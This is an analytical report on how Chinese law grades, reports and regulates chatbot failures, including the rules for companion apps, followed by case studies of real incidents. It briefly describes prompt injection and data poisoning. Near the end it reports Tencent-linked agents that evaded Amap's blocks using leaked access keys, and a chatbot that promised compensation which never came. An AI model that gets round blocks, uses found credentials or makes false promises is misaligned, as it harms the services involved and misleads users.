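| Incident | Grade under the Cyber Incident Measures | Deadline for telling the regulator | Must the company tell users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 1.2 million users' chats | Relatively major | 4 hours | Yes, unless its measures prevent harm |
| Hacker makes a chatbot service display banned text, with 40,000 views | Probably relatively major | 4 hours | No |
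| Chatbot itself writes banned text for 40,000 users | Probably none | No fixed deadline, but Article 14 requires a report | No |
| Chatbot insults one user | None | None | Only a reply if the user complains |

Suppose a company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a thief has copied the chats and phone numbers of 1.2 million users. The leak passes the threshold of one million people, so the company must report it to its provincial CAC by 1 p.m. It must also tell the police, because the theft is a crime. If it sends its first report at 1 p.m., it has until 1 p.m. on Thursday, according to the official form, to add the cause and likely consequences.

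The threshold is based on the number of people affected, and 1.2 million accounts might belong to only 950,000 people. The leak would then not be "relatively major" on this measure, although losses of more than 5 million yuan would still make it so. A company is unlikely to know the exact number by 1 p.m. Reporting by then and correcting the figure later would be safer, because the company risks a heavier penalty if it waits and the leak turns out to be larger.

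For banned text, the cause matters more than the number of readers. If a hacker changed the service's welcome message to a separatist slogan and 40,000 people saw it, the incident would pass the threshold of 10,000 views. At 100,000 views it would be major, and the provincial CAC would have an hour to tell Beijing. But if the model wrote the slogan in answer to 40,000 ordinary questions, the views would not count, because nobody would have attacked or altered the service.

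Some cases fall in between, such as when an attacker hides instructions on web pages that the chatbot reads, or slips material into its training data, so that it gives banned answers to everyone. That looks like an attack that altered the service, even though the attacker never broke into a server. If a user tricks the chatbot into writing a slogan in his own chat, the service stays the same for everyone else, so the thresholds probably would not apply, even if he posted a screenshot that thousands of people shared.

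A company may have four hours to report a slogan written by a hacker but no fixed deadline to report the same slogan written by its own model. This is odd because the Interim Measures treat the company as the producer of the model's text, which if anything makes it more responsible in the second case. The CAC probably wrote the two sets of rules for different problems and never combined them.

A chatbot's abusive reply to one user is not a cybersecurity incident, because it damages no network or data and has no real effect on society or the economy. The company might record it as a minor content incident under the Guide. National news coverage of a screenshot would not change the grade, because the insult still would not have harmed the system. The user's best option is to complain to the company under Article 15 of the Interim Measures.

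### Emergency plans and AI agents

Both instruments are part of a wider official effort to prepare for AI emergencies. In February 2025, China released a new National Emergency Response Plan that listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for public monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China should set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

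Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. They may be right, but the list also includes network data security, where most incidents are far from catastrophic, so we can't tell from AI's inclusion how severe an AI incident the drafters had in mind.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is clearer about this. TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, published it as non-binding guidance in September 2024, followed by version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. The Framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use and those to society as a whole. The risks it covers include help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over AI. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control as a principle. The Framework also proposes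 grading AI risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, whereas the grades in the Cyber Incident Measures depend on damage that has already happened.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions, have made some of these risks more immediate. Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators then restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

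The Cyber Incident Measures fit damage done by an AI agent much better than they fit a chatbot's bad answer. If an agent wipes a company's order records, faulty software has harmed data, which meets the definition of an incident. If the direct loss is more than 5 million yuan, the incident is graded "relatively major" and the four-hour deadline applies. But the company whose network was affected has to report it, and that company may only have installed the agent. The agent's developer might not learn of the failure unless its customer complained, and other customers could lose their data in the same way.

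### Does the system prepare for a catastrophe?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems and do much less to prevent catastrophes, which they define as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to adopt "frontier safety policies".

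Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. It tests its models for those abilities regularly and commits to specific precautions if a model develops them, such as restricting who can use it or delaying its release. Zhang and colleagues place these steps in the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and monitoring, where they find the current rules least developed.

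The details of the Cyber Incident Measures support this argument. A company must report data leaks, service failures and financial losses. It doesn't have to report a test showing that its new model can help make a nerve agent, because no harm has occurred. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, comes closer to the paper's proposal. It requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

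Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing before release and throughout a model's life. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework in July 2025 with "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Practice has lagged behind, and Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not release the results.

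One objection to the paper's remedy is that developers write these policies themselves and can weaken them. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development from its policy. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put the policies into law. That would stop a company from abandoning its policy altogether, but regulators would still need enough expertise to tell whether the danger points were set sensibly. GB/T 45654-2025 suggests that Chinese officials are willing to set detailed tests for AI models, though judging whether a model could help build a weapon is much harder than judging whether an answer contains a banned slogan.

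The existing rules would require some catastrophes to be reported after they began. If someone used a Chinese chatbot to plan an attack that cut off a city's electricity, the outage would pass the infrastructure threshold after ten minutes, and the grid operator would have one hour to report it. The chatbot company's own network would be unharmed, so the company would have no reporting deadline under the Cyber Incident Measures. It would have to report the attacker under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, but only once it discovered the misuse.

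## Extra duties for companion chatbots

The rules covered so far judge a chatbot by its individual answers or by damage to computers and data. Neither test works well for companion apps, whose users may talk for months to a character with a name, a personality and a memory of earlier chats. Some users come to depend on the character even though it never says anything banned. The Companion Measures are China's first rules written for this problem. The CAC issued them on 10 April 2026 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the State Administration for Market Regulation.

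Much of the official concern is about children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI rather than real people. Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) reports that Chinese policy discussions also often cited the American lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. When they wrote in February, China had had no such highly publicised case.

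### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 of the Measures covers services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China continuous emotional interaction. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures apply regardless of format, so they can cover a talking toy that befriends a child as well as a virtual boyfriend.

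Article 2 exempts customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, educational services and research tools, but only if they involve no continuous emotional interaction. A homework helper that asks a pupil every evening about her quarrels with friends could lose the exemption.

The Companion Measures add to the earlier rules without replacing them, as Latham & Watkins points out in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company that offers a companion chatbot must therefore still file its algorithm and report illegal output under Article 14 of the Interim Measures. The firm also notes that the Companion Measures, unlike the Interim Measures, do not mention foreign providers, and it thinks such providers are probably not covered.

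### Insults, dependence and manipulation

Article 8 bans the usual political and criminal content. It also bans content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm, and "language violence" that damages a user's dignity and mental health. This partly fills the gap that the Interim Measures left for insults, because the victim can be the user and nobody else needs to see the message. However, calling a user an "idiot" once may not count as language violence, and the companion chatbot rules don't cover an ordinary assistant that swears at someone who asked for help with code.

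Another clause covers pleasing users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships, but translators disagree on how to connect these parts. Latham & Watkins use "and", which suggests that a regulator must show damage to real relationships. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* uses "or", which would make induced dependence enough. The Chinese wording in Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) has only a comma at that point, and "and" is the more natural reading. On that reading, a company that made a user dependent might not break this clause if the user had no real relationships to damage.

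Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to addict users, control them psychologically or replace their social contact. An internal plan to increase the hours that lonely users spend in the app could be evidence of such a goal.

Article 8 also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. A character that threatens to leave unless the user buys it a virtual gift would likely violate this ban.

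### Notices, reminders and the right to leave

Providers must tell users that they are talking to AI. If a provider discovers signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user again with a pop-up or something equally prominent. Providers must also remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. California's companion chatbot law requires break reminders every three hours, and only for users the company knows are minors.

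When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. To explain why this matters, the researcher Xin Yanyan cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty when they said goodbye (*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, Legal Affairs Reference, 2026).

Reminders alone may do little for a user who already knows that the character is a machine and doesn't care. Yao Rong, an education professor, told the overseas edition of People's Daily that a company with pop-ups and a mode for minors has not necessarily done its duty, because its product may still be designed to keep people talking (*给"AI陪伴"划定安全边界*, 2026).

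### Children and older users

Article 14 bans companion services from offering virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18. Other companion services need a guardian's consent if the user is under 14. Services must identify minors and normally switch them to a special mode, with options for time limits and regular reminders of the real world. They must also let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block characters and limit spending.

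For older people, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. People with mental illness get no similar protection until they show signs of distress or dependence. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and proposes adding a person's mental state. This would protect more of the people at risk, but companies would need to collect or infer users' health information.

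### What changed from the December 2025 draft

The CAC published its draft on 27 December 2025 and accepted comments until 25 January 2026, according to its consultation notice. The table compares the final text with the English translation of the draft in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

| Subject | Draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
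| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction, with listed exclusions | Narrower |
| Monitoring users | Assess their emotions and degree of dependence | Identify safety risks they face | Narrower |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A human takes over the chat, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Narrower |
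| Serious financial danger | Contact someone if the user is elderly | Contact someone whatever the user's age | Wider |
| Two-hour reminder | Take a break | Watch the time | Weaker |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual intimate relationships; guardian's consent for other services only under 14 | Stricter for intimate roles, looser for other services at 14 to 17 |
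| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and warnings | Narrower |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information in chats | Narrower |
| Major safety risks | Act, keep records and report to the authorities | Act and keep records | Narrower |
| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan | Stricter |

The draft's rule on human takeover would have required staff to be available day and night. Singer and Sheehan also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. They correctly expected the CAC to soften the rule on training data, because almost all Chinese developers train their models on users' chats.

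Guardians also lost the power, included in the draft, to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs asked what a company should do if a 15-year-old objected to losing years of conversations. The final text lets users copy or delete chats, without mentioning guardians.

### Security assessments and reports to the province

Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and send the report to its provincial CAC in any of these situations:

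- it launches a companion service or adds a companion feature
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service poses a risk that could affect national security or the public interest

The CAC can add other triggers, and provincial or national officials can order an assessment. The two user thresholds are the same as in the draft. Small apps also need an assessment, because launching the service requires one.

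The report must cover how the app recognises and handles users in extreme situations, how the company deals with complaints, and how it has corrected major safety problems. It must also include hours of use and users' ages. Just Security notes that the report has no separate heading for dependence, so officials would have to infer it from figures like these. Provincial offices review the reports on paper each year, but the Measures do not expressly require companies to write new ones annually. A suicide linked to an app that had already passed both user thresholds might not appear in any report until something else triggered an assessment.

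Removing the duty to report major risks matters more. Article 23 of the draft concerned major risks "involving users", and a report under it might have given officials the name of a suicidal person. Article 24 of the final text concerns major risks in the service itself. A company that discovers one must keep records and respond, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service.

Privacy may have been a good reason to drop reports about individual users, but it does not explain why companies have no duty to report a dangerous service. Article 14 of the Interim Measures still covers a character that encourages suicide, since such output is very probably illegal content, but it does not help with a character that keeps users dependent through flattery, because its output may contain nothing illegal to report. The Measures treat dependence as a harm but do not require companies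 to report cases of it.

### A user writes of suicide

Article 12 requires companion app companies to ask users at registration for their age and for necessary details such as an emergency contact. People's Daily found that apps including EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number.

For several weeks, a user tells a companion chatbot that she is exhausted and sees no point in anything. If the company discovers that she is in extreme distress, its chatbot must promptly write calming replies and encourage her to seek help. If she then writes that she will kill herself before morning, the company must intervene, for example by offering her suitable help, and promptly contact her brother.

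Article 13 does not set a time limit in minutes, require a person to read the conversation, or mention the police or an ambulance. A company could argue that it had complied by showing the user a helpline number and sending her brother an automatic text message, even if he was asleep and didn't see it until morning.

The company must keep network logs as the law requires. The Measures do not require a separate file on each crisis, but the company would need some record of how it handled such cases to write its next assessment. It does not have to notify the CAC that night or publish anything. The article also does not require it to tell the woman that it has contacted her brother.

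If the character had encouraged her, for instance by promising that they would be together after her death, the reply would break Article 8. It would very probably also trigger Article 14 of the Interim Measures, including the duty to report to the authorities. Officials could summon the company's head for a formal talk, and if she came to harm, the fine could reach 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000). But the company still would not have to tell her brother what the character had written, so he might learn that she was in danger without learning that the app had contributed to it.

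Under the Companion Measures, a 16-year-old should not have access to a virtual boyfriend, and if she sent the chatbot a message showing she was in crisis, the company would have to contact her guardian. The Companion Measures would not apply if an adult sent the same message to a work assistant she used only for spreadsheets. The Interim Measures do not require a provider to contact anyone close to a user in crisis.

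### The case for regulating dependence

Just Security argues that a product designed to create dependence can cause harm even if it never mentions self-harm or pretends to be human. Companies have a commercial reason to design such products. According to *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), reporters from the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps in April and May 2026 and found that some charged users to unlock intimate storylines.

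Companion chatbots can also help people. Just Security cites an American study in which nearly one in five adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, of whom 91.7% found it helpful. It mentions other research in which brief chats eased loneliness. These findings are a good reason not to ban companion chatbots for adults, and the Measures do not ban them. The findings are weaker evidence about long-term use, since a person can find each conversation comforting and still withdraw from friends over a year.

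### Vague limits

The Measures do not define "continuous emotional interaction". Zhang Ying, in *从"功能漂移"到"成本倒逼"* (2026), calls one result "function drift", in which people come to depend on a general chatbot not designed as a companion. Regulators could respond by judging the conversation instead of the product. Hong Yanqing, a member of TC260, has proposed applying the draft along these lines, according to Singer and Sheehan. He would count an exchange as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style.

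Those conditions would give companies something to test. But Hong wrote them before the final text added the word "continuous", and they don't specify how many conversations make a relationship. TC260 had asked for submissions for a supporting standard by February, and an official at the national electronics standards institute was still calling for such standards when the Measures took effect.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the hardest problem was deciding when to intervene, because there are no numerical criteria for addiction or for a crisis that needs a human response. In a hypothetical app with 100,000 monthly users, 100 of whom are in danger, a detector that finds 90% of those people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If the company contacted the user's family after every alarm, about 11 families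 would receive a false warning for each one that received a correct warning.

### Privacy

To detect a crisis, a company has to analyse conversations that users regard as private. The real-name checks make a leak more harmful, because it could connect someone's intimate chats to an identity number and a relative's phone number. The contact may also be the wrong person to call, such as a violent father, and Article 13 has no express exception for such cases.

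The CAC reduced the intrusion on users' privacy. It removed the general duty to assess emotions, and Article 13 requires companies to protect privacy while they look for risks. Users can copy and delete their chats. Some monitoring is still unavoidable, because a company has to watch for signs of dependence to warn the users who show them. A limit on how long companies may keep the results would help, but the Measures don't contain one.

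### The burden on companies and users

Some companies warned that rigid rules would slow innovation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). The commentator Tian Feng told Southern Metropolis Daily that small platforms unable to pass the assessment would disappear. Article 9 eases the burden somewhat by letting a company match its staff and content controls to the type and size of its service. But a start-up must still pay for age checks, crisis detection and an assessment before it has many customers.

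The largest companies withdrew first. Yuanbao shut down the characters that users had built on its app, and Doubao and Qwen did the same two weeks later, around 15 July. Zhang Linghan explained that platforms could not check every character for hidden companionship features, so they closed the whole function. Just Security observed that smaller apps kept running. If users move to those apps, they may have weaker protection than before.

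The closures also hurt some of the people the rules are meant to protect. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Other users lost characters modelled on dead relatives. Phoebe Zhang argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (2026) that policymakers should also find ways to support people who seek comfort from AI companions.

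The Measures did not require these closures, and ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. But Article 20 only requires providers to announce the end of a service in advance and sets no minimum notice period. Doubao and Qwen users had about ten days' notice. That is very little time for someone who is dependent on a chatbot, and a longer notice period would have been a small burden on the companies.

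### Enforcement since July 2026

Local officials began acting before the Measures took effect. After Southern Metropolis Daily's tests, the CAC office in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had the app EchoMe removed from app stores until it fixed its problems, and it had not returned by 21 July. MoMood suspended its whole service from 21 May to make changes. A campaign by Shanghai's CAC office removed 14,000 AI characters that broke the rules.

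Compliance was patchy in the first days after 15 July. On the app Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机), the same reporters found new identity checks but also many sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. Jiemian's *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线* (2026) found that most AI toys for minors did not yet meet the requirements. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated the day the Measures took effect, stated only that the app "may" require age verification.

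On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reports that the campaign's targets include AI characters that produce suggestive content. It also says the second stage will check how apps control switching into and out of their modes for minors.

The CAC's notice of 2 September, *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), identifies four platforms by partly masked names. Their AI characters had produced obscene content or other content harmful to minors. The notice lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as measures against platforms that refused to correct the problem, but does not specify which platform received which. It does not cite the Companion Measures. The misconduct, like that in the criminal case against another companion app's developers, involved content that regulators could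 already punish under older rules. None of these cases shows how an official would prove that a chatbot had made someone dependent.

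## What companies did when their chatbots misbehaved

Chinese law rarely requires a company to tell the public about a chatbot failure, so people learn about failures from users, journalists and whatever the company chooses to disclose. The two best-documented recent cases, both from early 2026, involved Yuanbao, a Tencent chatbot available as an app and inside the company's messaging service, WeChat.

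### Insults to a user who wanted help with code

On 2 January 2026, a user called Jianghan posted screenshots and a screen recording of an exchange with Yuanbao on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Jianghan had asked Yuanbao to fix a bug that stopped an emoji or sticker feature from responding to double-clicks. According to Business Insider's *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026), Yuanbao called the request "stupid", told the user to "get lost" and added, "If you want an emoji feature, go use a plugin yourself." Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, translates a longer reply that accused the user of wasting other people's time every day.

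The chatbot insulted the user twice within two hours, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article. The user wrote that none of the prompts contained prohibited or sensitive language.

Tencent replied on Saturday in the comments under the post. It apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". It said it had checked its system logs and that the user had done nothing to cause the abuse. It also denied that an employee had written the replies, which some people online suspected. It promised an internal investigation and improvements to prevent similar incidents.

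The post was gone by Monday morning, and the news reports do not explain who removed it or why. Tencent had apologized in a comment on that post, so the apology presumably disappeared from RedNote too, but it survived in screenshots and press reports.

Most accounts describe one affected user, but the technology news site TechNode reported that multiple users had shared screenshots and recordings. If that is right, the fault was more common than Tencent suggested in its reply.

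### An obscenity in a New Year greeting

About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao to make a festive greeting image. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) has the fullest account. The man gave about five instructions, changing his request each time because he disliked the result. He said he used no banned words or suggestive expressions. The early images were harmless, but in the last one Yuanbao replaced a wish for a happy new year and a smooth career with an obscene insult about the reader's mother.

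The greeting image could have spread further than the January insults, because people make such images to send to others. Anyone who forwarded it without checking would have insulted their own friends or colleagues.

Tencent again apologised in a comment under a post about the incident. It said the model had produced abnormal output while processing a conversation with several rounds of requests and replies, and that it had urgently corrected the problem. TechNode and Wallstreetcn both noted that Yuanbao had also insulted users in January.

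Wallstreetcn reported Tencent's reply on 25 February, nine days after Lunar New Year's Eve. The reports do not give the date of the original complaint, so Tencent may have been slow to reply, or the man may have waited before posting.

### What Tencent did not explain

"Abnormal output" describes what users saw without explaining why it happened. In the statements that the press quoted, Tencent did not say which model was responsible. Yuanbao had offered DeepSeek's R1 alongside Tencent's own Hunyuan model since early 2025, so the January fault could have been in either one. Tencent also did not say how many other users had received abuse, why its filters had let an obscenity through, what the January investigation had found, or whether the two incidents had the same cause.

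The January claim that the fault was rare can be roughly checked against Yuanbao's usage. The South China Morning Post wrote that tens of millions of people used Yuanbao each day and that there had been no earlier reports of insults. If 30 million people each sent ten messages a day, a fault affecting one reply in a million would produce 300 abusive replies daily, and somebody would probably have complained. So the fault was either rarer than that or new, perhaps because of a recent change to the model.

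But a fault that rare would almost never hit the same person twice by chance. If it affected one reply in a million, a user who sent 50 messages would have about a one in 800 million chance of getting two insults. It is much more likely that something in Jianghan's conversation made abuse probable. "Low-probability" may be accurate as an average over all users, but we can learn very little from that average about the risk to people who have that kind of conversation.

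Li quotes an industry analyst's guess that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes in its training data. This fits the January replies, which read like an irritated programmer's answer to a beginner, but it fits the greeting image less well. In both cases, the user kept asking for changes. A language model continues the conversation it is given, and in text written by people, a long series of complaints and corrections often ends with someone losing their temper. Tencent's February explanation is consistent with this but not detailed enough to confirm it.

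A company can have decent reasons to say little. Its engineers may not know the cause, since it is often hard to trace one answer to anything specific in a model. A precise description could also help people provoke the same fault on purpose. Neither reason would have prevented Tencent from searching its logs for similar replies and publishing how many it found.

### A learning tablet and a children's watch

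Earlier cases in China mostly involved politics. In 2017 Tencent removed two chatbots made by other developers from its chat app (Fortune, 2017). Microsoft's XiaoBing had written that its "China dream is to go to America", and Turing Robot's BabyQ had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Fortune could not reach Tencent or Microsoft for comment.

The first prominent case after the Interim Measures took effect came in October 2023. Social media users shared photos of a complaint to iFlytek, an AI company that sells study tablets for schoolchildren. A child's tablet had displayed an essay that called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters could not verify the complaint, and iFlytek did not answer its questions.

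iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, told Chinese media that a supplier had provided the content for a trial. He said the company had punished the supplier and its own staff and had strengthened its content review. Jiemian's *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news* reports that Liu also said the company deleted the essay immediately.

iFlytek's shares fell by almost 10% on 24 October, the day it launched a new model, which wiped more than 10 billion yuan off its market value. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0* considered the scandal the most probable reason. It also mentioned the company's poor results, and Jiemian put the fall in profit over the first three quarters at 76%, so the essay may not deserve all the blame.

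In August 2024 a parent in Henan province posted an answer from a children's smartwatch made by the company 360. The child had asked whether Chinese people were the smartest in the world. The reply, translated in VOA's *Smartwatch insults Chinese as authorities struggle to tame AI* (2024), mocked Chinese people's facial features and said the stupid ones were "the stupidest in the world". It also cast doubt on whether China had invented the compass, gunpowder, paper and printing.

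The company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, responded the same day. He said the watch had copied the answer from public websites and that this was not AI in the strict sense. He also said the company had removed the harmful content and was upgrading the watch to an AI version, though he acknowledged that AI models sometimes talk nonsense. Users had filled his comment section with demands for an apology, and the company's shares fell 3.69% the next day, according to RADII's *Tech Firm Qihoo 360 Faces Scandal Over Smartwatch’s Racist “AI Hallucination”*.

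China Media Project (2024), a research group that studies Chinese media, doubted Zhou's account. The company had advertised the watch on the shopping site JD.com as having an "AI voice support function" and had a history of denials about the software on its children's watches. Still, the watch had been on sale since 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and VOA's translation of the answer begins with a statement that it came from 360's search engine. Zhou was probably right about where the text came from, even if the advertising had led parents to expect something else.

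OECD's *Chinese Children’s AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024) describes watches that gave answers slandering Mao and denying the Nanjing Massacre. According to the entry, the manufacturers (360, Xiaomi and Little Genius) said the answers came from other companies' data or from unofficial firmware. They deleted the answers and said they would improve their moderation.

Explanations like these shift the blame and may also have legal consequences. If a supplier wrote the essay about Mao, or the watch copied its answer from a website, the company could argue that no AI had generated the text, so the Interim Measures did not apply. Older rules on online content would still apply.

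### The apology DeepSeek never made

In July 2025 Chinese media wrongly reported that DeepSeek had apologised to the actor Wang Yibo because its chatbot had falsely linked him to a criminal case. The chatbot, not the company, had written the apology, which cited a court judgment that did not exist. Several outlets published it without checking.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025) collects more than 20 Chinese articles on the affair, most of them from 4 July. According to one, fans had induced the chatbot to write the apology. Others describe a loop in which a chatbot invents something, the media repeat it, and other chatbots draw on the coverage. The original rumour had already damaged Wang's reputation, and the false apology gave the rumour more publicity while appearing to clear him.

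Journalists made most of the corrections. According to one summary in the OECD collection, DeepSeek denied issuing an apology, but the collection contains no explanation from the company of how its chatbot came to write one.

The mistake is understandable because a chatbot can write a fluent corporate apology on request, and a screenshot of it looks much like a real statement. Even Business Insider, in its article on Yuanbao, attributed some of Tencent's reply to the chatbot.

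A chatbot's apology can also mislead users. In June 2025 a user complained that DeepSeek's chatbot had made up a research result, the team behind it and the team's plans to commercialise it. When the user reported the error in the chat, the chatbot apologised and offered compensation, according to Jingshi Live Streaming's *Netizens claim DeepSeek promised compensation of 3000 yuan due to incorrect information* (2025). The user said the money never came. The chatbot in the Hangzhou case made a similar offer, also worthless. Users might reasonably think such an exchange counts as a complaint to the company, but quite possibly no employee has seen it.

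### False answers that other people corrected

Sometimes the company that a false answer describes issues the correction. In February 2025 people posted false claims online that various companies were working with DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's chatbot repeated them. Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) counted 12 listed companies that had issued denials in the previous week. Unlike most private people whom a chatbot describes falsely, listed companies have investors to reassure and an established way to publish corrections.

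In March 2026, state broadcaster CCTV's annual consumer rights programme reported on businesses that charge clients to get their products recommended by AI models, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026). The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a chatbot that recommended a wristband called the Apollo 9, with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". The wristband did not exist. Someone had planted the false claims online to demonstrate that chatbots would repeat them.

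The Star's article does not name the chatbot. Viewers learned about a weakness that may affect many services, but people who had asked that chatbot for shopping advice could not tell that they were affected.

Some companies don't respond to questions about their chatbots' mistakes. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, found that many of China's widely discussed hallucination cases involved ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has more than 345 million monthly users. In one case, the user later deleted their post about the incident, and reporters got no reply from Doubao or ByteDance. Chinese social media users treat Doubao's mistakes as a running joke about its "cheeky" personality, which probably reduces the pressure on ByteDance to explain them.

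### Tencent's AI agents

Tencent had to explain itself again in October 2026, this time over AI agents. On 14 October, the safety research group Swarmchasers reported that agents running on infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud had tried to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. It recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were looking for harmless details, such as which entrances people commonly use at parks, museums and zoos, but they kept trying after Amap blocked them. They sent requests through other websites and used Amap access keys they had found in public software code.

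Most attempts failed. Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main anti-bot defences, although some requests returned information through cached pages and other services.

Tencent responded two days later on X, a platform blocked in mainland China. The company said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, that its own Hunyuan models were not involved, and that nobody had targeted Amap deliberately. It promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report, says this appears to be the first known case of a major Chinese company acknowledging rogue actions by AI agents.

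The public learned more about this incident than about either Yuanbao case, including the dates, the number of attempts and the methods. Nearly all of this information came from Swarmchasers. The researchers could study the agents because the agents' requests left traces outside Tencent, whereas a chatbot's insult leaves traces in the company's logs and on the user's screen.

### What the incident databases add

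Two public databases recorded the Yuanbao cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1382* covers the insults, which it dates to 2 January and classes as exposure to toxic content. It links to one press report, the Business Insider article, while the database has 16 reports on the 2017 chatbots that questioned the Communist Party. The difference reflects which stories interest the international press more than how serious the failures were.

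The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news articles. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* counts the January case as an incident that caused psychological harm. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* says the February image violated the man's personality rights, a group of rights in Chinese civil law that includes reputation and dignity. That conclusion was generated by AI and is not a court ruling, and the OECD warns readers not to treat these entries as its official views.

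The monitor's classifications are also inconsistent. It labelled most articles on the false DeepSeek apology as reports of an incident, one as a "hazard" because it found no confirmed harm, and a few as background information.

Both databases are useful for finding cases and preserving details after a post disappears. But they depend on the press, so they miss failures that nobody publicised, and we can't work out which chatbot misbehaves most by counting their entries.

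### How the responses compare

| Case | Who made it public | Company apology | Cause the company gave | Action the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek tablet, 2023 | Social media users | None reported | A supplier's trial content | Deleted the essay, punished staff, tightened review |
| 360 watch, 2024 | A parent | None quoted | Text copied from websites | Removed the content, upgraded the software |
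| False DeepSeek apology, 2025 | Social media users, then the press | Only the false one | None reported | None reported |
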